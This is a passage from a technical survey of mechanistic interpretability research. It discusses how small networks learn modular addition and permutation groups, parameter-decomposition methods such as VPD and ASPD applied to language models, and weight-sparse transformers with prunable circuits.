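Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't occur in practice. They examined the MLP units' weighted sums before the rectifier and grouped the units by frequency.

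If attention had already added the angles, all pairs with the same sum would land on the same point of a circle, whereas if it had only averaged the embeddings, the pairs would fill a disc. The networks produced the disc, both those with ordinary attention and those with constant attention, and two dimensions explained more than 99 percent of the variation. These included trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published.

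The paper also explains when the disc appears. Suppose that each unit receives

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

If φ and φ′ are equal in every unit, the group of units depends only on the two coordinates of the midpoint, which gives a disc. If they vary independently, the group represents the circles for a and b separately, which takes four numbers and gives a torus, the surface of a ring. Networks without attention that receive the two embeddings side by side produced the torus. So the networks don't all represent their inputs the same way, even though the disc is a projection of the torus.

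The disc is good evidence against the claim that attention adds the angles. But it is compatible with most of Nanda and colleagues' evidence, which concerns the embeddings, the MLP activations after the rectifier, and the logits. Their polynomials for the MLP units contained products of sines and cosines, but applying a rectifier to a sum of cosines also produces these products.

This account is harder to reconcile with two other findings. Nanda and colleagues reported that two of the four attention heads in their network computed approximately second-degree polynomials, whereas a midpoint contains only first-degree terms. The measures that separated Clock from Pizza also need another explanation. A response at doubled frequencies could explain why the logits depend only weakly on a − b. The asymmetric gradients may reflect how the output would change if an embedding moved slightly away from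 its learned position. No actual input moves an embedding, so two networks could treat all real inputs the same way and still have different gradients.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose a more general description, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. On a clock, the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 determine the hour. If both remainders are 1, the first limits the hour to 1, 4, 7 or 10 and the second limits it to 1, 5 or 9, so the hour must be 1. A prime modulus has no such factors, but each frequency arranges the numbers around the circle in a different order. A unit that follows a cosine is active on a stretch of neighbours in that order. Combining several frequencies narrows the candidates to the right answer, much as combining the two remainders does.

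This account correctly predicts that networks need few frequencies. The paper's theorem assumes that the frequencies are random and count equally. For a modulus of 113, six such frequencies are enough to put the right answer ahead of all others by a tenth of the maximum score, with 95 percent probability. For a modulus of a million, 14 are enough. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

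The scheme describes the steps in less detail than the Clock or the Pizza does, though. Any cosine is positive on one stretch of the reordered circle, so if the units follow cosines, the central claim about when they are active is almost automatically true. Both algorithms fit the scheme because it doesn't specify how a network combines a and b.

The 2025 papers therefore unify the variants at different levels. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make a specific claim about what reaches the MLP layer, which holds for the examples with either kind of attention. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still summarised the learned algorithm as trigonometric identities implementing modular addition. That summary still describes the scores well, but it does not specify which steps produce them.

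### From numbers to permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set whose elements can be combined in pairs and where every element has an inverse that undoes it. The permutations, or rearrangements, of five items form another group, with 120 elements. Two permutations are combined by carrying out one after the other, and the result can depend on the order.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to combine such elements. They generalised the trigonometric algorithm using representations, which assign a matrix to every element so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying matrices. If ρ(x) is the matrix for x, the proposed steps are

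1. look up ρ(x) and ρ(y),
2. multiply them, which gives ρ(xy),
3. score each answer z by the trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

For modular addition, ρ(a) is a rotation by the angle wa, and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)). For permutations of five items, the most commonly learned representation with more than one dimension was the standard one, which uses 4 × 4 matrices. Its trace is one less than the number of items a permutation leaves in place. The score of z is therefore one less than the number of items that xy and z put in the same position. The right answer scores 4, and no other answer scores more than 2.

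The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely used the standard representation and a simpler one, which records only whether a permutation consists of an even or odd number of swaps. Together, the two representations explained all of the variation in the embeddings, to within rounding, and 85 percent of the variation in the logits. In the hidden units that used the standard representation, the product ρ(xy) accounted for only 11 percent of the variation, but removing it raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55. Removing the parts that depended on x or y alone had no effect.

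These results show which matrices are relevant, but not that the network multiplies them. As with modular addition, the output weights need a signal about xy to produce the answer, so removing that signal would cause errors however the network had computed it.

### Units that rule answers out

Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for the even-odd representation, whose matrices are single numbers. Nearly every unit received only a few distinct values from each input. These values were constant on cosets, which are sets of permutations such as "all those that move item 5 to position 1".

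Suppose a network has to carry out y and then x, and one unit checks whether the result moves item 5 to position 1. We assign the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to positions 1 to 5.

- The left embedding contributes the value of the position from which x moves an item to position 1.
- The right embedding contributes minus the value of the position to which y moves item 5.

If the two positions match, the contributions cancel, and item 5 ends up in position 1. If x fills position 1 with the item from position 2 and y moves item 5 to position 4, the contributions add up to 2 + 2 = 4. The unit is then active and lowers the scores of all answers that move item 5 to position 1. A second unit with opposite signs covers the cases where the sum is negative. There are 25 combinations of an item and a position, and ruling out the wrong ones leaves a single permutation.

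The coset account explains why the evidence for representations had looked convincing. Two permutations share one of these cosets for each item they put in the same position. The scores from counting shared cosets are therefore always 1 higher than those from the trace in the standard representation, and counting requires no matrix multiplication.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five items. Removing the units that didn't fit the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the networks. They then tested the account by changing the networks in several ways, and the results went in the directions they had predicted.

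### The same interventions on a group without cosets

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated these interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no cosets that a network could use in this way, but the results went in the same directions.

| Change to the network | Accuracy, permutations | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
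|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the rectifier with an absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.2% |

Stander and colleagues had considered the improvement from absolute values particularly good evidence for the coset account, since the representation account didn't predict it. But ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and in these networks the x/2 contributions approximately cancel when the units are summed. Using |x| therefore roughly doubles the useful signal, whether or not the network uses cosets. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but they gave little reason to prefer it to the alternatives.

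### One description from two

Wu and colleagues found that each unit's weights are combinations of the entries of one representation's matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had reported, and are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had reported. Neither earlier account specified how the units fit together.

The standard representation permutes five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, one for each item. The network projects these vectors onto a single direction, which gives five numbers, v₁ to v₅, like the values 4 to −4 in the example above. The network has at least one unit for each of the 25 pairs of vectors, and all these units use the same direction. Each unit's output weights depend on the same pair of vectors as its input weights.

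For a possible answer z, let π be the permutation that remains after undoing both inputs, π = x⁻¹zy⁻¹. Apart from a constant that is the same for all answers, the 25 pairs together give z a score proportional to

−Σ ReLU(v_π(m) − v_m)

where the sum runs over the five positions m. If z is right, π leaves everything in place, so every term is zero. If z is wrong and the five values differ, π moves something to a position with a larger value, and the score is negative. With the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the best wrong answers swap two neighbouring positions and score −2.

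This also explained why Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learned the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The other representation needs at least ten vectors instead of five, and therefore 100 units instead of 25.

### The descriptions as proofs

Wu and colleagues then tested the descriptions with compact proofs, which calculate a guaranteed accuracy from the weights. They trained 100 networks on permutations of five items. Running a network on all 14,400 pairs took 2.2 seconds on average and showed that nearly all answers were right.

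The proof based on the combined description replaces the weights with an idealised version that follows the description exactly. In that version, the logits depend only on π, so the correct answer leads by the same margin for every pair of inputs, and one run measures that margin. The proof then bounds how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. The proof took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of the 100 networks. The average guarantee was 50.4 percent, because it was near 100 percent for about half of the networks and zero for most of the rest.

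Wu and colleagues report that they could not get a useful bound from either of the earlier explanations alone. The proof based on cosets guaranteed 0 percent accuracy for every network. The coset account doesn't determine the values that a unit assigns to the different cosets, or most of the output weights, so the proof has to allow for the worst possible values. The representation account treats the multiplication as a black box, so a proof based on it can't simplify that step.

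The proof technique may be partly responsible, as with the proofs for networks that find a maximum. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some worst-case assumptions in the coset proof may have been stricter than necessary.

Inspecting the weights helped to explain the combined description's failures. In 45 of the 100 networks, the description was wrong because the projection direction varied between units or some pairs of vectors were missing. In the other 55, the average guarantee was 91.7 percent. All 100 networks had the properties that Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues had identified, so checking for those properties would not have revealed which networks worked differently. Wu and colleagues suspect that the networks with missing pairs approximate the full sum, much as the networks for modular addition approximate an integral. They don't fully understand the networks in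 which the direction varies, but these tend to have larger weights and a higher loss.

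## Splitting the weights into parts that can be described one by one

The networks that researchers described for modular addition and permutations each did only one task, and the researchers knew what that task was. A language model does many tasks with the same weights, and nobody has a complete list of those tasks. To describe such a model, researchers first have to divide it into parts simple enough to describe separately.

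A network can spread one function over many hidden units or attention heads, which makes these obvious parts hard to describe one by one. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) studies a small network whose 50 hidden units approximate 100 separate functions, each of the form x + ReLU(x) for a different input x. The network has too few units to give each function its own. Each function uses several units, and each unit contributes to several functions, so a description of a single unit would mix fragments of unrelated functions.

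Sparse autoencoders describe a model by its features instead of its units, but they leave out the weights, so Goodfire, the company behind much of the work in this section, looked for another way to divide a model. A transcoder imitates what a layer computes, but it is a wider layer with its own weights, so it may produce similar outputs in a different way. Transcoders also tend to split features. A bigger transcoder can have more and narrower features than a smaller one, even when the layer they imitate only multiplies its input by a single matrix.

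### Four requirements

Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves. The simplest kind of piece is a rank-one matrix, u vᵀ. Multiplying an input x by it gives (v · x) u, so the piece measures how much of the direction v the input contains and writes that amount of the direction u to the output. A decomposition expresses each weight matrix as a sum of such pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

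The pieces are parameter components. (Strictly speaking, a component can combine several rank-one pieces, but most analyses look at them singly.) There may be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. Since any matrix is the sum of rank-one pieces in endlessly many ways, the methods look for a sum that meets four requirements:

- The components add up to the original weights.
- Each input needs as few of them as possible.
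- Removing any of the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

Take the matrix [2 1; 1 2], where the semicolon separates the rows, and suppose that its inputs are always multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1). One possible decomposition is

[2 1; 1 2] = [1.5 1.5; 1.5 1.5] + [0.5 −0.5; −0.5 0.5]

For the input (1, 1), the matrix gives (3, 3), which comes entirely from one component, P, because the other, Q, gives (0, 0). For (1, −1), the matrix gives (1, −1), which comes entirely from Q. Each input therefore needs only one component. The matrix is also the sum of its columns, [2 0; 1 0] and [0 1; 0 2], but with that split both inputs need both components. If the inputs were multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1) instead, splitting by columns would be better. The best decomposition therefore depends on the inputs as well as the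 weights.

The third requirement rules out cheating with components that cancel each other. Suppose the input (1, 0) also occurs. The matrix maps it to (2, 1), and both P and Q contribute. To use only one component for this input, one could add R = [2 0; 1 0], which handles (1, 0) by itself, and −R, which keeps the sum correct. Each input then seems to need only one of P, Q and R. But removing −R while keeping R changes the output for (1, 1) from (3, 3) to (5, 4). Without the third requirement, one could give every training input its own component, producing a lookup table that adds up to the weights but doesn't explain how the network works.

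### Three methods

The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in early 2025. Each of its components was as large as the entire network, so 100 components took 100 times as much memory. It used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered for an input, and these estimates are often poor. Researchers also had to specify in advance how many components a typical input needs. The method found the expected components in toy networks, but only within a narrow range of settings, and the components were about 10 percent too small.

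The stochastic method of Bushnaq and colleagues, from June 2025, uses rank-one components, which take much less memory. It replaces the gradients with a direct test. Small auxiliary networks predict the importance g of every component for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each component by

m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with g = 1 stays as it is, one with g = 0.4 keeps at least 40 percent of its size, and one with g = 0 may disappear. Training adjusts the components so that the altered network still gives the original outputs, while a penalty pushes every g towards 0. Nobody has to choose the number of active components beforehand. On a toy network that squeezes five inputs into two numbers, the method found five components, which matched the columns of the weight matrix in direction and were within about 1 percent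 of the right length.

Removing components at random rarely produces the worst case, though. If many supposedly unneeded components have small effects that roughly cancel, removing only the ones that lower a logit raises it a lot.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found that after training with random removal alone, they could still find removals that made a language model's predictions worse than random. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore adds an optimiser that searches for the most damaging values of r, and trains the components to withstand these as well. An unlimited search would be too strict, because it could exploit small effects that might only be noise from circuits the input doesn't use. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they make the optimiser use the same values of r for every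 text in a batch, which makes it harder to exploit the noise in a single text.

VPD also does more to meet the fourth requirement. A rank-one matrix can still combine two unrelated functions that are rarely active together. VPD adds a penalty for each component that grows slightly faster than the number of positions s at which the component matters, roughly as s · log₂(1 + s). A component that matters at 1,000 positions adds about 10,000 to the penalty, while two that matter at 500 positions each add about 9,000 in total, so separating the two functions lowers the penalty.

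### A language model in 10,000 components

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model they had trained on ordinary text and code. The model has four layers, six attention heads per layer and 67 million parameters. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold 28 million of the parameters, but not its embeddings. VPD had room for 38,912 components but used about 10,000. An average position in a text needs 205 of them. For each matrix, VPD puts whatever the components don't capture into a remainder, which it treats as unneeded for every input.

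The table shows the model's loss on new text when it runs on the components without the remainder. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Components in use | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
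| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The components add up to nearly the whole model, but using only the few that VPD marks as needed for an input gives a considerably weaker model.

Adversarial removal does far more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 if two models make identical predictions. After 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, the divergence was 0.83, which means the tokens the original model expects became about 2.3 times less likely, on a geometric average. After 160 steps, it was 25. For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8 from the original. The third requirement therefore holds only against a fairly weak search. Bushnaq and colleagues think much more robustness is achievable, but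 they don't know how much a decomposition should have.

With a similar number of active parts, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders that replaced the same model's MLP layers. This comparison was uneven, because VPD trains on the model's final outputs and transcoders usually train on each layer's activations. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final outputs too, some beat VPD, increasing the loss by 0.23 compared with VPD's 0.42. But of these new transcoders, those trained on clean inputs from the original model did badly when they received the errors of earlier transcoders, and vice versa, with increases of 1.6 to 3.5. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in all the conditions tested.

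Feature splitting was also much less of a problem for VPD than for transcoders. When the researchers varied the number of available components by a factor of eight, VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them each time, by a stricter count than before. The number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

### One attention behaviour in several heads

Decomposing the query and key matrices also decomposes the attention scores. For head h, the score between the current position t and an earlier position s is a sum over pairs of a query component q and a key component k:

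Σ_q Σ_k (v_q · x_t) (v_k · x_s) · (u_q,hᵀ R u_k,h)

Here x_t and x_s are the rescaled stream vectors, u_q,h and u_k,h are the parts of the write directions that belong to head h, and R is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the positions. Friedman and colleagues similarly split attention scores into pairs of features, but here the pairs come from the weights, and each pair can act in all six heads at once.

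The second layer uses 15 query components and 48 key components, and one query-key pair accounts for most of its attention to the preceding tokens. Both components in the pair matter at nearly every position, and their interaction is strongest at short distances in several heads. Removing the query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query component had no noticeable effect on that attention. Describing each head separately would have split this one mechanism into several.

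It would also have mixed different mechanisms together. The head that looks most like a "previous-token head" gives only about 60 percent of its attention to the previous token. The same query component also interacts with a key component for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, which directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Another query-key pair connects forms of "to be" and similar verbs with an earlier "it", but it is not very selective, and a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

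### A pronoun and a bracket

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues recalculated the importance of each component, this time requiring the components to preserve only this prediction. This left 150 components. They then used gradients to estimate how strongly each component influences the later ones.

In one notable path, MLP components in the first layer respond to "princess". Attention in the last layer then carries the information that the word is female to the position of "lost". Removing the last component on this path changes the top prediction to "his". In a second notable path, MLP components respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The researchers found 160 components for "The prince lost", and 95 of them were also among the 150 found for the "princess" prompt, at the same positions.

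A simpler search, without adversarial removal, returned six components for "princess", nearly all of them from these two paths. With everything else removed, they give "her" a probability of 0.895, which is higher than in the full model. When the optimiser chose which of the other components to keep, the probability fell below 0.0005. Under the same test, the 150 components still gave "her" a probability of 0.443. The six components promote "her" but don't suppress the alternatives that other parts of the model promote. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have this flaw, because most circuit searches don't include an adversary.

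For "< u , v", the model predicts the closing bracket ">" with a probability of 0.547, using 158 components. Attention in the second layer moves information about the opening bracket to the position of "v". In the third layer, this information helps form a query that specifically matches opening brackets and similar symbols. Removing two MLP components lowers the probability of ">" to 0.046, and the model predicts other closing symbols instead. The model apparently still represents that something is open, but not which kind of bracket it is.

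### Editing one component by hand

If a component has a single function, changing the component should change that function and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons such as ":)". They found six components in the third MLP layer that are active on the first character of an emoticon but hardly at all on the same character elsewhere. They chose one and replaced its write direction u with a new direction w:

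W′ = W − u vᵀ + w vᵀ

The new direction raises the logit of the letter "o", so the edited model tends to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o". Most other colons are unaffected because the read direction v stays the same.

For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained small corrections to the same matrix, using a standard method called LoRA. Corrections trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit, both near emoticons and in other text. Those trained on ten examples had fewer side effects near emoticons but more elsewhere. The manual edit needed no training examples of its own, but finding the component required decomposing the whole model first. The researchers say they picked this task because a few of the model's components seemed to do nothing else.

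### Decomposing part of a model

Researchers often want to explain only one behaviour. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decompose only the weights that matter for a chosen set of inputs, and give each matrix a catch-all component for everything else. The catch-all stays in place during training on general text, but during training on the chosen inputs an adversary can remove it, so the other components have to produce the output without it. The general text is necessary because the chosen inputs may not constrain how a component responds to other inputs. When they trained without general text, removing components had severe side effects on other text.

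From the same four-layer model, they extracted 1,638 components for CSS, the language that specifies the layout of web pages, using about 7 percent of the compute of the full decomposition. A model made of only these components stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. The divergence was at least 2 on every other language tested, and on English text the model mostly predicted "the".

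Vigouroux and Sharkey also decomposed a 12-layer model for just two inputs, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers usually continue with "np" and "pd". Some of the 248 components mattered for only one of the two lines. Removing those for one line erased its completion and left other text almost unchanged. Exchanging the write directions of two such components, with some rescaling, made the model complete "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". The training doesn't optimise for such exchanges, so this is better evidence for the components than the removals. The researchers tried only two pairs, and they describe short memorised phrases as a relatively easy target. If the model has a backup mechanism for the same behaviour, the catch-all might absorb it unnoticed.

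### One matrix of a larger model

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) decomposes only one matrix of Qwen-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The matrix is an attention output matrix in layer 17. The method, ASPD, trains a sparse autoencoder together with the matrix's components. Each autoencoder feature switches one component on or off, and the active components have to reproduce the matrix's output rather than the model's final prediction, which gives a more direct training signal in a deep model.

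Cao and colleagues gave a language model four texts on which one component is active and one on which another component is active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It was right 57 percent of the time for ASPD and 22 percent for VPD, where chance is 20 percent. They also removed the components with the strongest estimated effect on a chosen feature. For ASPD, the effect of this removal was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as the effect of removing random components, while for VPD it was only 0.9 times as concentrated.

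These results don't show that ASPD meets the four requirements better, because it drops two of them. Its components don't have to add up to the weights, and nothing in its training makes unneeded components removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues found that adding objectives for these two requirements gave mixed or worse results on their measures. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their approach, so the concerns about transcoders may partly apply to ASPD too. VPD's low scores could also be due to its settings, several of which Bushnaq and colleagues say need extensive tuning for each new model. Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small and found components that fit the known circuit for identifying indirect objects.

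### Whether the components belong to the network

A decomposition may partly reflect the method that produced it. In the toy network with 100 functions, the first method split the output matrix into 100 components, one per function. The stochastic method found 50 rank-one pieces that always act together and so form a single block. But with a stronger penalty on importance, it produced roughly one piece per function. Bushnaq and colleagues later traced most of this to a flaw that let components take negative multiples. They had not been sure in advance which decomposition was right, even though the network was tiny and they had designed its task.

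Runs of VPD on the language model from different random starting points also disagree. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each read or write direction with the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was about 0.5, compared with 0.13 before training. For whole rank-one components it was only 0.28. Transcoders trained on final outputs were no more consistent, but those trained layer by layer reached 0.6 to 0.8. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that many decompositions may be equally good. If so, a component can pass all four tests without being the only correct one, much as several circuits could explain the XOR networks of Méloux and colleagues.

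Components that are always active together are especially hard to separate. In the two-by-two example, if every input contained some of both (1, 1) and (1, −1), every input would need both P and Q, so the number of components would give no reason to prefer P and Q to the columns. In the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the reply to a question about this concedes that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer that all act at every position.

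### From components to an algorithm

A component's read and write directions are exact, but the label describing what it does is not. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, label each component in about eight words, using up to 30 texts in which the component mattered and statistics on the surrounding tokens. They noticed that some labels were incomplete. For instance, the labels of two query components omitted that these components are active mainly right after the first token of a text. Feature labels written from examples had the same weakness, and decomposing the weights doesn't remove it.

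The network that predicts how much each component matters also has no description. Based on the dimensions in the paper, it has about 540 million weights, roughly 19 times as many as the matrices it helps decompose. The original model runs without it, but anyone who wants a rule for when a component matters has to work the rule out from the network's predictions or from the model itself.

Even with perfect labels, the graphs for the pronoun and the bracket would not be algorithms, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge. The graphs show gradient-based estimates of how strongly one component influenced another on one prompt, and nobody could calculate the model's output from them. A program would also have to specify what happens when several components feed into the same MLP unit. From their first measurements, the researchers suggest that these interactions are simpler than they could have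 been, but they call the evidence far from definitive.

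## Networks trained with few weights, and rules for single weights

Parameter decomposition breaks down an existing network, but one can also train a network to be simpler from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly every weight is exactly zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread one concept over hundreds of places, and a person can look at all of its connections.

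### Forcing weights to zero

The networks resemble GPT-2 and learn to predict Python code. Training starts with every weight in use. After each update, the training program keeps the entries of each weight matrix that are largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix may keep two of the entries 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the program keeps 0.9 and −0.4. The other two still receive updates, so either can later replace one of the kept entries if it grows large enough. The number of weights kept falls steadily over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest networks.

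Gao and colleagues also keep only the largest quarter of the activations wherever a layer reads, computes or writes. They add one dense table that scores each possible next token from the current token alone. The table stores common pairs of tokens so that the few remaining weights don't have to.

### Pruning a circuit for one task

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the network must choose between two next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that can do it. A node is a neuron, one coordinate of a query, key or value vector, or a point where a layer reads or writes one channel (one number) of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

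1. Every node gets a switch, much like the gates that Huang and colleagues used to shorten their programs. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over the training text.
2. Gradient descent sets the switches, trading task loss against the number of nodes left on. A switch jumps between off and on, which gives no useful gradient, so the program uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead.
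3. A search finds the number of nodes at which the loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right token, on a geometric average.

The circuit is sufficient for the task in that it still works when the rest of the network is frozen. To test whether it is also necessary, Gao and colleagues froze the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the network running, and the task loss rose sharply.

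### Closing a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the training data, an opening mark usually forms one token with the bracket before it, `("` or `('`, and the network has to end the string with `")` or `')`.

1. In the first MLP layer, neuron 863 detects `("` and neuron 2790 detects `('`.
2. Both neurons write to channels 985 and 460. Channel 985 becomes positive after either token, so it marks an opening quotation mark of any kind. Channel 460 becomes positive after `("` and negative after `('`.
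3. In layer 10, attention head 82 computes its key from channel 985 and its value from channel 460. Its query is nearly the same everywhere, so the last position attends to the opening mark and retrieves its type.
4. The head writes the result to channel 83. A positive value favours `")` and a negative one favours `')`.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the opening mark has an attention score of 6 and nine other tokens have scores of 0. The mark then gets 98 percent of the attention. If the other tokens have values of 0, channel 83 receives about 1.96 when the mark is double, with a value of 2, and about −1.96 when it is single, with a value of −2.

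Two checks on general code give the description some support beyond the task. First, channel 83 is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere, although Gao and colleagues say they picked this node because it was unusually clean. Second, fixing the query at a constant raised the loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 for deleting it, so a constant accounts for most but not all of what the query does. The circuit uses only 9 of the 41 edges that connect its two neurons and its attention channels to the rest of the network, and the description does not explain the other 32.

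### Mistakes predicted from a circuit

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with `]`, or with `]]` if the list is nested. A head in layer 2 attends equally to all tokens so far and writes the share of opening brackets to the stream. A head in layer 4 then checks whether this share exceeds a threshold.

This algorithm should misclassify long nested lists as flat, because two opening brackets among 20 tokens give the same share as one among 10. The full network did start to output `]` as nested lists got longer. It also closed a flat list with `]]` when an earlier comment contained an unmatched bracket, as the circuit predicts. The bracket program that Huang and colleagues extracted also averages tokens, but it compares the shares with that of a token that occurs exactly once, so the length of the text cancels out.

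The successful predictions are better evidence than the circuit's small size, because they concern the whole network on new inputs. But the published circuit leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons that seemed redundant, and Gao and colleagues rescaled two values by hand to compensate. The six remaining channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the omitted parts have another 1,217.

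### Smaller circuits and what they cost

Pruning a dense network with the same loss on general code as the sparse network gave circuits with about 16 times as many edges, averaged over the tasks. Some of this difference is automatic, because a dense network has nearly every possible edge between its nodes. A replication, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), counted nodes instead. On two language tasks, the sparse networks had smaller circuits than a dense one. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse networks had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

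For a network of fixed total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Making the network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. But sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense ones of similar ability. Current chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered weights waste most of that capacity. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse networks will never be as efficient as dense ones, and they rule out training a frontier model this way. They also had trouble keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed both problems as unsolved.

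### Small circuits that mislead

Drori found that pruning can produce a neat circuit that the full network doesn't use. In one test, "is" counted as the correct next word after a man's name, and "when" after a woman's. The network had no reason to have learned this rule, yet about 30 of its nodes were enough for more than 95 percent accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

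In one circuit for the sensible version, a head spreads its attention evenly, but in the full network the same head attends strongly to the name. The pruned head still works because the remaining value nodes respond almost only to names. Testing whether the circuit is necessary might not reveal that it omits this attention pattern, because removing those value nodes could also damage the full network.

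In another task, the network should continue "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him", referring to Leo. All the examples used for pruning had one male and one female name, so choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name also gave the right answer. When both names had the same gender, the full network gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 percent. Many of the 77 circuits that had met the pruning target gave it a probability near zero, because they relied on the second name.

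Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average, which usually gave smaller circuits and may have made them less faithful. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing either. Drori blames the pruning and draws no conclusion about sparse training. The six components that were enough to predict "her" came from a search with the same weakness.

### A rule for one weight

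A circuit explains one task, but the same weight may matter for others. Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim therefore study weights one at a time, on general text. Their goal, according to *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), is a short piece of code that predicts when a given weight matters. They published an automated version of the method in July 2026.

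1. Set the weight to zero and find the positions in a text where the network's predictions change most.
2. Show these positions to a language model, which writes 100 candidate conditions in Python. Each one can examine the current token and up to eight tokens on either side.
3. For each condition, keep the weight at zero except where the condition is true, and measure the loss.
4. Do the reverse, restoring the weight only where the condition is false.

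Let L₀ be the network's normal loss, L₁ its loss without the weight, and L the loss with the weight partly restored. The share of the damage that is undone is

1 − (L − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

This is called the recovery in step 3 and the inverse in step 4. The condition's score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse.

Suppose the normal loss is 2.3400 and deleting the weight raises it to 2.3410. If restoring the weight only on "import" and "from" gives 2.3401, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else gives 2.3408, the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of the recovery (0.9) and one minus the inverse (0.8), so it is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if the recovery is at least 0.75, the inverse is at most 0.25, and the condition is true at no more than half of all positions. A condition that is true at a random 30 percent of positions would have a recovery of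 about 0.3 and an inverse of about 0.7, so it would score about 0.3.

The language model might also find a condition that fits one text by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored the conditions again on ten separate samples of text that the model had not been given. Their robust rate counts a nonzero weight only if its score on the new text passes and is reliably higher than an uninterpretable weight would get.

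| Network | Text | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from OpenAI | Python code | 15% |
| Sparse, from Drori's replication | Simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori's replication | Simple stories | 1.5% |
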